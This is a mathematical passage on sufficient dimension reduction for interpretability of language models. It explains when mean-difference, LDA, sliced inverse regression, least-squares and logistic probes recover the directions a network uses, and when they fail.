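If $U$ is the whole activation space, the central subspace lies inside it whatever the label, and the result tells us nothing. This is probably the usual case. Transformers normally rescale an activation by something close to its length before reading it. Suppose a network reads only the first coordinate of the rescaled activation:

$$F(h) = \frac{h_1}{\sqrt{h_1^2 + \dots + h_p^2}}$$

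Changing any coordinate changes the length, and so generally changes the output. $U$ therefore has all $p$ dimensions, although the output depends on only one number, the length.

We need a measure of how much each direction matters. The gradient $\nabla F(H)$ lists how fast the output changes as each coordinate of $H$ changes. Multiplying the gradient by its own transpose and averaging over inputs gives the matrix

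$$M = E\left[\nabla F(H)\, \nabla F(H)^{\top}\right]$$

For any direction $v$ of length one, $v^{\top} M v$ is the average squared rate at which the output changes along $v$. Each eigenvalue of $M$ is this average for its own eigenvector. Engineers use the same fact to find the inputs that matter most to a simulation, as in *Identifying sensitivity-dominant parameters via active subspaces in reduced-order modeling of fluid dynamics* (2026). An eigenvalue of zero means that moving along the direction has no effect at the activations in the data. (These must be gradients of the model's own output, since the gradients of a predictor fitted to labels would describe the labels.)

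In the rescaling example, with 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates, the average squared gradient along $h_1$ is roughly 17 million times the average along any other coordinate. The eigenvalues distinguish $h_1$ from the other directions, although the definition of $U$ does not.

However, the eigenvalues depend on the units of the activations. Let $F(h) = h_1 + 0.01h_2^2$, with both coordinates standard normal. The gradient is $(1,\, 0.02h_2)$, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 0.0004, and the second coordinate looks negligible. If the network stored $h_2$ at a hundredth of its size and the next layer scaled it back up, every output would be the same, but the eigenvalue for that coordinate would rise to 4. Giving the coordinates equal variance before comparing eigenvalues removes this ambiguity. Containment doesn't depend on the units, because an invertible change of coordinates transforms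 $U$ and the central subspace by the same rule.

Squaring the gradients before averaging them also matters. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which averages the gradients themselves. A Jacobian is a matrix with one gradient for each output. The lens assigns each token the average direction that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these directions may span the entire activation space.

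Averaging Jacobians without squaring can hide a direction the network uses. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) constructs an example with two equally influential directions. Moving along one has the same effect in every context, but the effect of moving along the other reverses sign in half of the contexts, so the averaged Jacobian gives it no weight. The two would have equal eigenvalues in $M$, because squares can't cancel. The paper also computes 768 Jacobians for each of four open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and finds that the averaged Jacobian looks quite unlike the individual ones.

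Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026), in *Shaped SAEs*, used an averaged Jacobian to divide the 2,304 dimensions of one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model from 2024, into 1,536 "live" directions and 768 "quiet" ones. Influence on the output fell quickly from one direction to the next. But they warn that a quiet direction may still matter in some contexts, as Ostrow and colleagues' example would suggest.

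Shafran and Geva come closer to estimating $M$ for a language model. They studied four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. For each context, they computed a version of the squared-gradient matrix that measures changes in the model's probabilities for the next token. They summarised its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ by an effective dimension:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

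This equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Depending on the model, the median was between 23 and 47, or about 1 per cent of the available dimensions.

$U$ may be far larger than the few dozen directions that matter in any one context, because it has to cover every context and the important directions change from one to the next. Shafran and Geva also computed the direction that would best promote a given concept in each context. In most of the models, the directions for the same concept in different contexts had an average cosine similarity below 0.2, even in late layers.

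They then averaged the matrices over many inputs and restricted linear probes to the 128 leading eigenvectors. The labels came from outside the network and recorded whether a text written by another model expressed a given concept. The restricted probes had a median accuracy of 90.4 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for ordinary probes, but they worked 17 to 118 per cent better as steering directions, depending on the model. The improvement in steering is more informative than the accuracy, because many sets of 128 directions might support an accurate probe. It suggests that ordinary probes put much of their weight on directions that predicted the concept but barely affected the output.

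### Labels that need only part of the used subspace

Containment runs in one direction only. Suppose a network outputs

$$F(h) = h_1(1+h_2^2)$$

and we label each input by the output's sign. The sign depends only on $h_1$, so the central subspace is the first axis. But the output depends on both coordinates, so $U$ is the plane. A researcher who concluded that the network ignores $h_2$ would be wrong.

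Using the output as the label fixes this example. If activations can occur anywhere and $F$ is continuous, any subspace that is sufficient for $Y=F(H)$ must contain every direction $F$ depends on, so the central subspace equals $U$. It is therefore better to record a model's numerical score for "yes" than only whether it answered "yes". But a language model's full output is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the score for one answer may depend on only a few of the directions that affect the full output. For a question about refusal, it makes sense to define $F$ as the model's score for refusing, which gives a smaller $U$ that is relevant to the question.

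### The causal central mean subspace

Epidemiologists who study chemical mixtures have a similar problem. People with high exposure to one chemical may also differ from others in diet or income, so the combination of exposures that best predicts an outcome may not be the one that causes it. Hsiao, Chang and Nabi (2026) develop a method for this problem in *Causal Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Multiple Continuous Exposures*, building on a 2022 estimator by Nabi and colleagues.

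Let $Y^x$ be the outcome a person would have if we set their exposures to $x$. A subspace is causally sufficient for the mean if $E(Y^x)$ depends on $x$ only through its projection onto that subspace. The causal central mean subspace is the intersection of all such subspaces, if that intersection is also causally sufficient. The ordinary central mean subspace uses $E(Y \mid X=x)$, the average outcome among people whose exposures happen to be $x$, instead of $E(Y^x)$.

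To estimate the causal version from observational data, Hsiao and colleagues assume that the researcher has measured enough background variables to account for all confounding. They also assume positivity, which means that every combination of exposures can occur at every value of the background variables.

In one simulation with ten exposures and five confounders, the outcome's causal mean depended on only two of the exposures. With 5,000 observations, a standard estimator of the ordinary central mean subspace had an average error of 1.069, where zero is perfect. The best proposed method had an error of 0.026. The standard estimator chose three dimensions in every run, and the correct plane plus one surplus direction would give an error of 1, so it had apparently found the causal directions and added one that came from confounding. More data of the same kind wouldn't have removed the surplus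 direction, since it appeared in every run even at that sample size.

In the copying example, the output is $h_1+c$, where $c$ is a copy of $h_2$. The average output is $h_1+h_2$ when we observe the activation $h$, but $h_1$ when we set the activation to $h$, because $c$ has mean zero and doesn't respond to the intervention. So the causal central mean subspace is the first axis, which is also $U$.

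The causal central mean subspace can be smaller than the subspace the network uses. If the output is $h_1+h_2$ in half of all contexts and $h_1-h_2$ in the other half, the average effect of $h_2$ is zero, so the causal central mean subspace is the first axis even though the network uses both coordinates. If the label is a fact about the world, such as the year in which someone was born, editing Llama 2's activations doesn't change it, so the causal central mean subspace for that label contains only the origin.

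The estimator itself doesn't transfer well. With the text before the last token fixed, the activation at that token can take at most one value for each token in the vocabulary, but positivity requires values spread over the whole range. The method also has to estimate how the outcome or the exposures vary with everything else, which is already hard with the four chemicals and 305 births in Hsiao and colleagues' application. Unlike epidemiologists, interpretability researchers can take the easier option of setting the activation themselves and running the network.

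### What training does to the first layer

One might hope that training aligns the directions a network uses with those that carry information. Shuntuo Xu and Zhou Yu prove a result of this kind in *Neural Networks Perform Sufficient Dimension Reduction*. They assume that a response follows

$$y = f_0(B_0^{\top}x) + \varepsilon$$

where the $d$ columns of $B_0$ span the central mean subspace, $f_0$ is a fairly smooth function and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero. The network begins by projecting $x$ onto $d$ directions, which training can choose freely. Xu and Yu show that if the network is large enough and reaches the lowest possible expected squared error, those $d$ directions span the central mean subspace.

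The argument assumes that a network projecting onto the wrong directions loses enough information about $f_0$ for its error to exceed the noise variance by at least some amount $t$. This assumption rules out cases such as a constant $f_0$. A sufficiently large network with the right directions can approximate $f_0$ closely enough to bring its excess error below $t/4$, so the best network must have the right directions. Xu and Yu also prove that the estimate converges to the right subspace as the sample grows, provided that training finds the best fit to the sample.

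The simulations use at most 30 inputs. In a hard case with six inputs, three relevant directions and 1,000 observations, the network's average error was 0.075, compared with 0.554 for a kernel method and 0.924 for the best of the other classical methods. In a noisier case with 200 observations, the network did much worse than a classical method (1.197 against 0.367). On real weather data with 21 predictors, cross-validation chose an average of 19.6 dimensions, so there was little reduction to find.

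The theorem requires the first layer to have exactly as many directions as the central mean subspace. Without that requirement, Xu and Yu show only that the first layer's directions include the central mean subspace, and they could also include every other direction. The proof covers only the mean of the response. Xu and Yu suggest a different training loss for the full central subspace but leave its theory to later work.

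Other results describe how strongly a trained network weights its input directions. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares the first layer's weight matrix $W_1$ with the squared-gradient matrix $M$, computed for the inputs. In a five-layer network trained with a penalty on large weights, $W_1^{\top}W_1$ was proportional to $M^{1/5}$. The two matrices then have the same eigenvectors, but differences in influence appear smaller in the weights. A direction with 100,000 times the eigenvalue of another in $M$ would have only 10 times its eigenvalue in $W_1^{\top}W_1$. *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions* (2026) extends consistency results to every layer, provided the eigenvalues of the directions of interest are clearly separated from the rest.

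These results don't settle what happens when a researcher probes a language model for a concept. Xu and Yu's theorem relates a network's inputs to the response it was trained to predict. A language model is trained to predict the next token, while the researcher's label is something else, such as whether a film review is favourable. The model might use every direction that helps predict the next token and still carry information about whether the review is favourable in directions that its later layers don't use.

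## What mean differences, linear probes and sliced inverse regression estimate

Many formulas for finding concept directions are closely related, and several give exactly the same direction for a yes-or-no label. With unlimited data, most of them give directions in the central subspace if the activations meet the linearity condition, which requires the mean of $H$, given its projection onto the central subspace, to be a linear function of that projection. If the activations don't meet this condition, a formula can give the wrong direction even with unlimited data.

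### Sliced inverse regression step by step

A probe predicts the label from the activation. Li (1991), in *Sliced Inverse Regression for Dimension Reduction*, reversed this and estimated the average activation for each value of the label. This is easier because it replaces one regression on thousands of predictors with thousands of regressions on a single predictor, the label.

Sliced inverse regression (SIR) has five steps:

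1. Standardise the activations by subtracting the overall average and multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix.
2. Sort the inputs into slices by label value. A numeric label such as year of birth needs cut points, usually chosen so that the slices have equal numbers of inputs. If the label is a category, each category is a slice.
3. Average the standardised activations in each slice.
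4. Find the main directions along which these averages vary. These are the leading eigenvectors of the averages' covariance matrix, with each slice weighted by its share of the inputs.
5. Multiply those eigenvectors by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ to get directions for the original activations.

For example, suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 1 and 9. Three equal slices, for early, middle and late birth years, have average activations of $(-0.6,-0.6)$, $(0,0)$ and $(0.6,0.6)$, which lie along $(1,1)$. Standardising divides the second coordinate by 3, which puts the averages along $(3,1)$. SIR's last step divides the second coordinate by 3 again, which gives $(9,1)$. Most of the weight falls on the first coordinate because a shift of 0.6 is larger relative to that coordinate's usual variation than to the second's.

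Li tested the method on 400 simulated observations of ten independent normal predictors. The response was $x_1(x_1+x_2+1)$ plus noise, so the central subspace was a plane. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and ten slices, the first estimated projection had an average squared correlation of 0.92 with the closest projection in the true plane, and the second had 0.80. Doubling the standard deviation lowered the first average only slightly, to 0.89, but lowered the second to 0.55. Using 5 or 20 slices instead of 10 made little difference.

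### Why the averages lead to the central subspace

Shift the activations so that their overall mean is zero, and let the columns of $B$ span the central subspace. The linearity condition then states that, for some fixed matrix $C$,

$$E(H \mid B^{\top}H) = C\,B^{\top}H$$

To find $C$, multiply both sides on the right by $H^{\top}B$ and average over all inputs. The left side becomes $\Sigma B$ and the right side becomes $C B^{\top}\Sigma B$, so

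$$C = \Sigma B\,(B^{\top}\Sigma B)^{-1}$$

We can now work out the average activation among inputs with label $y$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
E(H \mid Y=y) &= E\big[\,E(H \mid B^{\top}H,\, Y)\;\big|\; Y=y\,\big] \\
&= E\big[\,E(H \mid B^{\top}H)\;\big|\; Y=y\,\big] \\
&= E\big[\,C\,B^{\top}H \;\big|\; Y=y\,\big] \\
&= \Sigma B\,(B^{\top}\Sigma B)^{-1}\,E(B^{\top}H \mid Y=y)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line takes the average in two stages, which doesn't change it. The second uses sufficiency: once we know $B^{\top}H$, the label adds no information about the rest of $H$, so we can drop $Y$ from the inner average. The third line uses the linearity condition. The fourth moves the constant matrix outside the average and substitutes the formula for $C$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives

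$$\Sigma^{-1}E(H \mid Y=y) = B\,(B^{\top}\Sigma B)^{-1}\,E(B^{\top}H \mid Y=y)$$

The right-hand side is $B$ times a short list of numbers, so it is a combination of the columns of $B$ and lies in the central subspace. If the overall mean isn't zero, the same result holds for the shift $E(H \mid Y=y)-E(H)$. The proof works for any relationship between the label and the projections, such as a curve, a threshold or a change in spread.

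The result guarantees only that SIR's directions lie in the central subspace, and they might span only part of it. *On Consistency and Sparsity for Sliced Inverse Regression in High Dimensions* (Lin, Zhao and Liu, 2015) lists a coverage condition alongside linearity. Coverage requires the vectors $\Sigma^{-1}\left(E(H \mid Y=y)-E(H)\right)$, taken over all label values, to span the whole central subspace. When linearity and coverage both hold, the subspace SIR estimates is the central subspace. A yes-or-no label gives SIR at most one direction, so coverage fails whenever such a label has a structural dimension of 2 or more.

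Least squares on a numeric label also stays inside. Its direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(H,Y)$, and with activations centred at zero,

$$\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(H,Y) = E\left[\,Y\;\Sigma^{-1}E(H \mid Y)\,\right]$$

Least squares returns one direction, whereas SIR can return several. That direction is a weighted average of the vectors that SIR uses. Under the linearity condition, those vectors all lie in the central subspace, so their average does too, a result that Dong and colleagues trace to work from 1989. Gurnee and Tegmark's year-of-death probe uses least squares with an added penalty on large weights.

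### Two classes, one direction

For a yes-or-no label, let $\delta$ be the average activation of the positive inputs minus that of the negative inputs, and let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are positive.

SIR has two slices. Their averages differ from the overall average by $(1-\pi)\delta$ and $-\pi\delta$, which lie on one line, so SIR returns $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$.

Least squares on a label coded 0 or 1 returns $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(H,Y)$. The covariance here is $\pi(1-\pi)\delta$, so the direction is $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ again.

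Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) returns $W^{-1}\delta$, where $W$ is the average covariance within the two classes. The overall covariance adds the variation between the classes:

$$\Sigma = W + \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta\delta^{\top}$$

Multiplying $W^{-1}\delta$ by $\Sigma$ therefore gives

$$\Sigma W^{-1}\delta = \left(1+\pi(1-\pi)\,\delta^{\top}W^{-1}\delta\right)\delta$$

The bracket is a single number, so $W^{-1}\delta$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ point the same way.

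The three methods agree exactly on any dataset as long as the covariance matrices are invertible and there is no penalty on the weights. This is an algebraic result that doesn't require the linearity condition or a large sample, so agreement between LDA and a least-squares probe is not evidence that their shared direction is right.

The raw mean difference is $\delta$, without the covariance correction. In the earlier example of two noisy copies, $\delta$ is $(1,1)$, and dividing each entry by its within-class variance gives a multiple of $(4,1)$, which spans the central subspace. Braun notes that LDA and the mean difference coincide when both classes have the same spherical covariance, with equal variance in every direction. They also coincide under the weaker condition that $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$.

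If a share $a$ of the activations' total variance lies along the LDA direction, the cosine similarity between that direction and the mean difference $\delta$ is at least $\sqrt{a}$. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used LDA to separate sycophantic responses from others in two models. In a Llama model, the LDA direction carried 84.7 per cent of the variance, which puts it within about 23 degrees of the mean difference if the study used the standard formula. In a Gemma model it carried only 0.1 per cent, so the two directions could be almost at right angles.

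Researchers sometimes leave out the inverse-covariance correction on purpose. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) uses the plain mean difference as a "truth" direction and adds the inverse covariance only to classify statements, which makes the method LDA. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also uses mean differences rather than a classifier's weights, because those weights partly serve to cancel noise. The mean difference gives the direction along which activations shift, which can differ from the direction that best reads the concept. Under the linearity condition, only the corrected direction is sure to lie in the central subspace.

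### When logistic regression agrees

Logistic regression has no such formula, so an algorithm has to search for the weights that minimise its loss. Li and Duan's *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (1989) gives three conditions under which logistic regression still finds the right line when the structural dimension is 1, even if the label's probability doesn't follow the logistic curve. The loss must be convex in the predicted score, the expected loss must have a proper minimum, and the activations must meet the linearity condition.

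Convexity does most of the work. Let the central subspace be the line through $\beta$, and take any weight vector $w$. Replace the score $w^{\top}H$ by its average over inputs that share the same value of $\beta^{\top}H$. Such inputs have the same label probabilities, and averaging the argument of a convex function can't raise its expected value, so

$$E\left[\ell(a+w^{\top}H,\,Y)\right] \;\ge\; E\left[\ell\!\left(a+E(w^{\top}H \mid \beta^{\top}H),\,Y\right)\right]$$

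where $\ell$ is the loss and $a$ the offset. By the linearity condition, the averaged score is a constant plus a multiple of $\beta^{\top}H$. Some multiple of $\beta$ therefore does at least as well as $w$, whatever $w$ was. If the structural dimension is larger, the same argument places the logistic direction somewhere in the central subspace, though not necessarily where least squares puts its own.

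Logistic regression doesn't need the linearity condition if the log odds of a positive label are a linear function of the activation, because it is then fitting the correct model. This exception doesn't apply to least squares with a yes-or-no label.

The condition that the loss has a proper minimum fails when a direction separates the classes perfectly. Without a penalty, the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights never converge to finite values, although their direction may still converge.

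### Gradients of a fitted predictor

SIR's two-class and multi-class forms are already in use on language-model activations under the name of LDA. With several classes, both methods solve the same eigenvalue problem, which *Semi-supervised Embedding Learning for High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2020) writes as

$$V b = \lambda\,\Sigma\, b$$

where $V$ is the covariance matrix of the group averages. The LDA results in Naowarat and colleagues' study of BERT and HuBERT are therefore SIR results too. The covariance method in the same study is the mean difference when there are two classes. The covariance correction alone therefore explains why gender in BERT stayed easy to predict after the removal of the LDA direction but not after the removal of the covariance method's.

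Other methods use gradients. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) trains a flexible predictor $f$ of the label from the activations, using a recursive feature machine, a kernel method that repeatedly reweights its inputs. It then computes the squared-gradient matrix $M$ for $f$, instead of for the network's later layers, and takes the leading eigenvectors as concept vectors.

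If the predictor is accurate, these vectors don't depend on the linearity condition. Suppose the mean of the label is $m(B^{\top}h)$ for some smooth function $m$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla E(Y \mid H=h) = B\,\nabla m(B^{\top}h)$$

Every gradient lies in the span of $B$, whatever the distribution of activations. Li considered using gradients in 1991 and thought the main difficulty was estimating derivatives when there are many predictors. Fitting a kernel machine to 4,096 coordinates presents the same difficulty, so gradient methods avoid an assumption about the activations but make estimation harder.

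*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) describes mean differences, linear and logistic regression, principal components and recursive feature machines. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes mean differences, probe weights and recursive feature machines. The table shows what the label-based methods estimate with unlimited data and no regularization penalty.

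| Method | Population target | Lies in the central subspace if |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, basic truth direction | $\delta$ | linearity holds and the covariance is spherical |
| LDA, SIR or least squares on a yes-or-no label | $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ | linearity holds |
| Least squares on a numeric label | $\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(H,Y)$ | linearity holds |
| SIR or LDA with several classes | span of $\Sigma^{-1}\times$ each class's shift in mean | linearity holds |
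| Logistic regression | minimiser of the expected loss | linearity holds, or the log odds are linear |
| Recursive feature machine | leading eigenvectors of the squared-gradient matrix | the predictor's gradients are accurate |

The conditions in the last column are sufficient and not always necessary.

### A bias that no sample size removes

Let $h_1$ be standard normal and let

$$h_2 = h_1^2 - 1 + e$$

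where $e$ is independent standard normal noise. The label is positive when $h_1$ exceeds 1. The central subspace is the $h_1$ axis.

Least squares needs two ingredients. The covariance matrix is diagonal, with variances 1 and 3, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are uncorrelated. The covariance with the label is about 0.242 for $h_1$ and exactly the same for $h_2$, since inputs with $h_1$ above 1 also have high values of $h_1^2$. Dividing each covariance by its variance gives weights in the ratio 3 to 1:

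$$\Sigma^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(H,Y) \propto \left(1,\tfrac{1}{3}\right) \propto (3,1)$$

This direction is about 18 degrees from the $h_1$ axis. SIR and LDA return the same direction, while the raw mean difference is $(1,1)$, which is 45 degrees from the axis. More data would only make the estimates converge more tightly on these wrong directions. The linearity condition fails because the mean of $h_2$ given $h_1$ is $h_1^2-1$, which is not linear in $h_1$.

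A researcher might not notice the error, because labelling an input positive when $3h_1+h_2$ exceeds 3 is right about 96 per cent of the time. The label explains 58 per cent of the variance of $3h_1+h_2$ but only 44 per cent of the variance of $h_1$. Li shows that SIR's first direction maximises this share, with or without the linearity condition. The condition guarantees that this direction, the projection most predictable from the label, belongs to the central subspace.

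Logistic regression does better here because the line $h_1=1$ is the only boundary that separates the classes perfectly, so as the unpenalised weights grow, their direction converges to the $h_1$ axis. In this example, a persistent gap between the least-squares and logistic directions would be a useful warning, but agreement between least squares and LDA would not be a useful check.

The error also depends on the label. If the label is the value of $h_1$ itself, least squares gives exactly the $h_1$ axis, because $h_2$ is uncorrelated with $h_1$. SIR with many slices returns the $h_1$ axis first but adds the $h_2$ axis as a second direction. The eigenvalues are close to 1 and 0.67, so the false direction looks strong, and it would still appear in a larger sample.

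With a milder curve, such as $h_2 = 0.1(h_1^2-1)+e$, the error for the threshold label would be under 6 degrees. Li likewise expected SIR to stay close to the right directions under mild violations, and cited earlier evidence that least squares isn't very sensitive to them. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, study the size of the error for least squares when the true relation isn't linear.

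It is possible to remove the bias entirely if we know the density $p(h)$ of the activations. Stein's identity, which Arya, Bhattacharjee and Sriperumbudur (2026), in *Kernel Single-Index Bandits*, use to find a single direction, replaces each activation by its score, $S(h) = -\nabla \log p(h)$. For a smooth relation between label and activation,

$$E\left[\,Y\,S(H)\,\right] = E\left[\,\nabla E(Y \mid H)\,\right]$$

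The right-hand side is an average of gradients, so it lies in the central subspace. For normal activations the score is $\Sigma^{-1}(H-E(H))$, and the formula reduces to least squares. In the example, the score is $(h_1-2h_1e,\; e)$ and its average product with the label is $(0.242,\, 0)$, exactly along the $h_1$ axis. The threshold isn't smooth, but the direct calculation still works. Arya and colleagues assume that the score function is known. Using the formula on a language model would require estimating the score in thousands of dimensions.

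### Do activations meet the linearity condition?

Every elliptical distribution, meaning one that an invertible linear map can make rotationally symmetric, meets the condition for every subspace. The normal distribution is an example. Activations don't have to be elliptical, because the condition only concerns the label's central subspace. The two noisy copies form two clusters, so their distribution isn't elliptical, but they meet the condition exactly because, within each cluster, any projection that is uncorrelated with $4H_1+H_2$ is independent of it and has the same mean in both classes.

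The general argument for linearity comes from high-dimensional geometry. Hall and Li (1993), in *On almost Linearity of Low Dimensional Projections from High Dimensional Data*, showed that when standardised data have many dimensions, most directions $\beta$ have the following property: given the projection onto $\beta$, the mean of every other projection is a nearly linear function of it. They extended the result to several randomly chosen directions. Leeb (2013) showed that the variance of one projection given another is also approximately constant, which some estimators based on spread require. Statisticians often rely on this argument. For example, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Distributed Estimation Framework for Sufficient Dimension Reduction Based on Conditional Moments*, cite the view that linearity is a mild requirement when there are many predictors and the structural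 dimension is small.

But a concept direction can be one of the exceptions that Hall and Li's result allows, even in high dimensions. If we add 4,094 independent standard normal coordinates to the 18-degree example, for a total of 4,096, almost every direction nearly satisfies the linearity condition. The $h_1$ axis still doesn't, and least squares still returns $(3,1,0,\dots,0)$. Training shapes particular directions, and researchers then choose labels that those directions predict well, so there is little reason to treat the central subspace as a random draw.

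Measurements on open models differ on how close activations are to a normal distribution. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that single neurons in a Llama model and in GPT-2 have average skewness near 0 and kurtosis near 3, the values for a normal distribution. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes the activations entering certain layers as mostly single-peaked and roughly normal, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. *RDQ* (2026) reports that 27 of the 32 layers in LLaMA-3-8B fail a test of normality (although it lists six that pass, which would leave 26) and that one layer's activations have two peaks. With enough data, such a test rejects normality even when the departure is trivial, so *Neurons Speak in Ranges* also set a threshold for how large a departure has to be to matter.

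The condition can fail even when each coordinate is normally distributed. In the example, we could apply an increasing function to $h_2$ that makes it exactly normal. Each coordinate would then pass a normality test, but $h_2$ would still be high when $h_1$ is very high or very low, so the condition would still fail. Failing a normality test doesn't show that the condition fails either, since many elliptical distributions aren't normal.

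The lengths of activations are also only weak evidence that activations follow an elliptical distribution. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured them at the last token of 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. After the first three layers, the standard deviation of the length was between 1.7 and 8.5 per cent of its mean. Normally distributed activations with equal variance in 4,096 directions would give about 1.1 per cent, and unequal variances would give more, so the measurements are compatible with an elliptical distribution, but equally compatible with tight clusters at the same distance from the origin. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that a model's outputs lie on an ellipse, because normalisation fixes the length of the final activations. But an elliptical distribution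 also requires the points to be spread evenly over the ellipse, after rescaling.

Clusters and outliers are the most likely sources of trouble. Suppose a dataset covers three topics whose average activations form a triangle, and a concept direction runs along its base. The mean activation then rises and falls as we move along the concept direction, much like $h_2$ in the example. Li advised removing outliers and separating clusters before running SIR. Researchers can separate topics, but separating clusters that correspond to the label would remove the variation they want to study.

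Transformers tend to produce outliers, which are enormous values in a few fixed coordinates, mainly at the first token of a text. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tried to prevent them in models of 160 and 290 million parameters by giving each model a protected channel for its answer, but the outliers reappeared inside that channel. Researchers can avoid many of them by leaving out the first token, for example by recording only the last token of a longer text.

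None of these measurements tests the linearity condition, but a direct test takes fairly little compute. It sorts the inputs into slices by their projection onto the estimated direction and averages the activations in each slice. If the condition holds, the averages fall on a straight line, apart from sampling noise. The test amounts to running SIR with the projection as the label, and any clear second direction is evidence of a curve. Li mentions a similar use of SIR to find the directions that violate the condition most seriously. In the 18-degree example, the averages would curve visibly. A straight line would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the test uses the estimated direction and the condition applies to the true one.

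## Directions that these estimators miss

Methods based on group averages can find only the directions along which those averages differ. A concept may also depend on directions along which the spread of activations changes, or on several directions in combination. These methods can miss such directions even with unlimited data and perfectly normally distributed activations.

### Why two classes give one direction

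Suppose a label has $k$ classes. Let $\pi_j$ be the share of inputs in class $j$, and let $\delta_j$ be that class's average activation minus the overall average. The overall average is the weighted average of the class averages, so

$$\pi_1\delta_1 + \pi_2\delta_2 + \dots + \pi_k\delta_k = 0$$

Each of these shifts is a linear combination of the others, so together they span at most $k-1$ dimensions, and multiplying them by $\Sigma^{-1}$ doesn't add any. SIR and LDA can therefore return at most 27 directions for the 28 professions in the BERT study, 6 for the days of the week and 1 for a yes-or-no label. Least squares and logistic regression also return one direction for a yes-or-no label, because they fit a single weight vector.

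LDA returns only one direction for a yes-or-no label, even when the label's structural dimension (the number of directions it depends on) is much larger. So if a researcher runs LDA on refusals and gets a single "refusal direction", that isn't evidence that refusal is one-dimensional.

*Sufficient Dimension Reduction for Classification* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) applies this limit to slice-based methods in general. The limit holds for SIR, but slice-based methods that compare the classes' covariances can find several directions from two classes.

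### Equal means, different spreads

Let $z$ be a standard normal coordinate, and let the label be positive when $|z| > 1$. If $z$ represents how favourable a film review is, the label might be "expresses a strong opinion", which covers both very favourable and very unfavourable reviews.

Both classes are symmetric around zero, so both have a mean of zero. Their variances are very different. With $\varphi$ as the standard normal density, the positive class has variance

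$$E(z^2 \mid |z|>1) = 1 + \frac{2\varphi(1)}{P(|z|>1)} = 1 + \frac{0.484}{0.317} \approx 2.53$$

The overall variance is 1, which leaves about 0.29 for the negative class.

Since the class means are equal, the mean difference, LDA, SIR and least squares all give $z$ no weight. Logistic regression also gives it none. By symmetry, $w$ and $-w$ have the same expected loss, and because the loss is convex, a weight of zero does at least as well as either. The fitted probe predicts "no" for every input and is right 68 per cent of the time, although $z$ determines the label exactly.

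In a real sample, the two averages would differ slightly by chance. Scaling that difference to unit length would give a vector that looks like any other concept direction but is entirely sampling noise.

Cutting a numeric label into more slices doesn't help if the label is $z^2$ plus noise, because the mean of $z$ is then zero at every value of the label. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023) give this as a standard failure of SIR in *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products*. SIR does find the direction if the researcher uses a more informative label that separates raves from demolitions, because their average values of $z$ are 1.53 and $-1.53$.

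### A label that needs two directions

The exclusive-or of two statements is true when exactly one of them is true. When a model answers a yes-or-no question, "the answer is wrong" is the exclusive-or of "the correct answer is yes" and "the model answers yes". Let $z_1$ be positive when the correct answer is yes and $z_2$ be positive when the model leans towards yes. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent standard normal variables, and let the label be positive when their signs differ.

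Neither coordinate alone predicts the label, because the label is positive half the time whatever the value of $z_1$, and the same holds for the other coordinate. Together they determine the label, but no single direction is sufficient, so the central subspace is the plane.

Some single directions carry part of the information. The signs of $z_1$ and $z_2$ agree exactly when $|z_1+z_2|$ exceeds $|z_1-z_2|$, so a large value of $|z_1+z_2|$ makes agreement likely. A classifier that sees only the projection onto $(1,1)$ can be right 75 per cent of the time, but only with a nonlinear rule.

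Both class means are again zero, so methods based on averages find nothing. The classes differ in the covariance of $z_1$ and $z_2$, which is $2/\pi \approx 0.64$ when their signs agree and $-0.64$ when their signs differ.

Labelling the truth and the model's answer separately would solve the problem here too, because the averages of the four resulting classes, at $(\pm 0.80, \pm 0.80)$, span the plane. A later layer might compute whether the answer is wrong and store the result along its own direction, where an ordinary probe would find it, so a probe's failure at one layer is weak evidence about the next.

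### Comparing covariances

Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE), which Cook and Weisberg proposed in 1991, compares the covariances of the classes instead of their averages. Let $Z$ be the standardised activation, which has mean zero and the identity matrix $I$ as its covariance. If the label were independent of $Z$, each class would have covariance $I$ as well. SAVE measures how far the classes depart from this:

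$$M_{\text{SAVE}} = E\left[\left(I - \mathrm{Cov}(Z \mid Y)\right)^2\right]$$

It takes the eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues and converts them to the original coordinates, as SIR does. Without the square, one class's excess variance would cancel another's shortfall.

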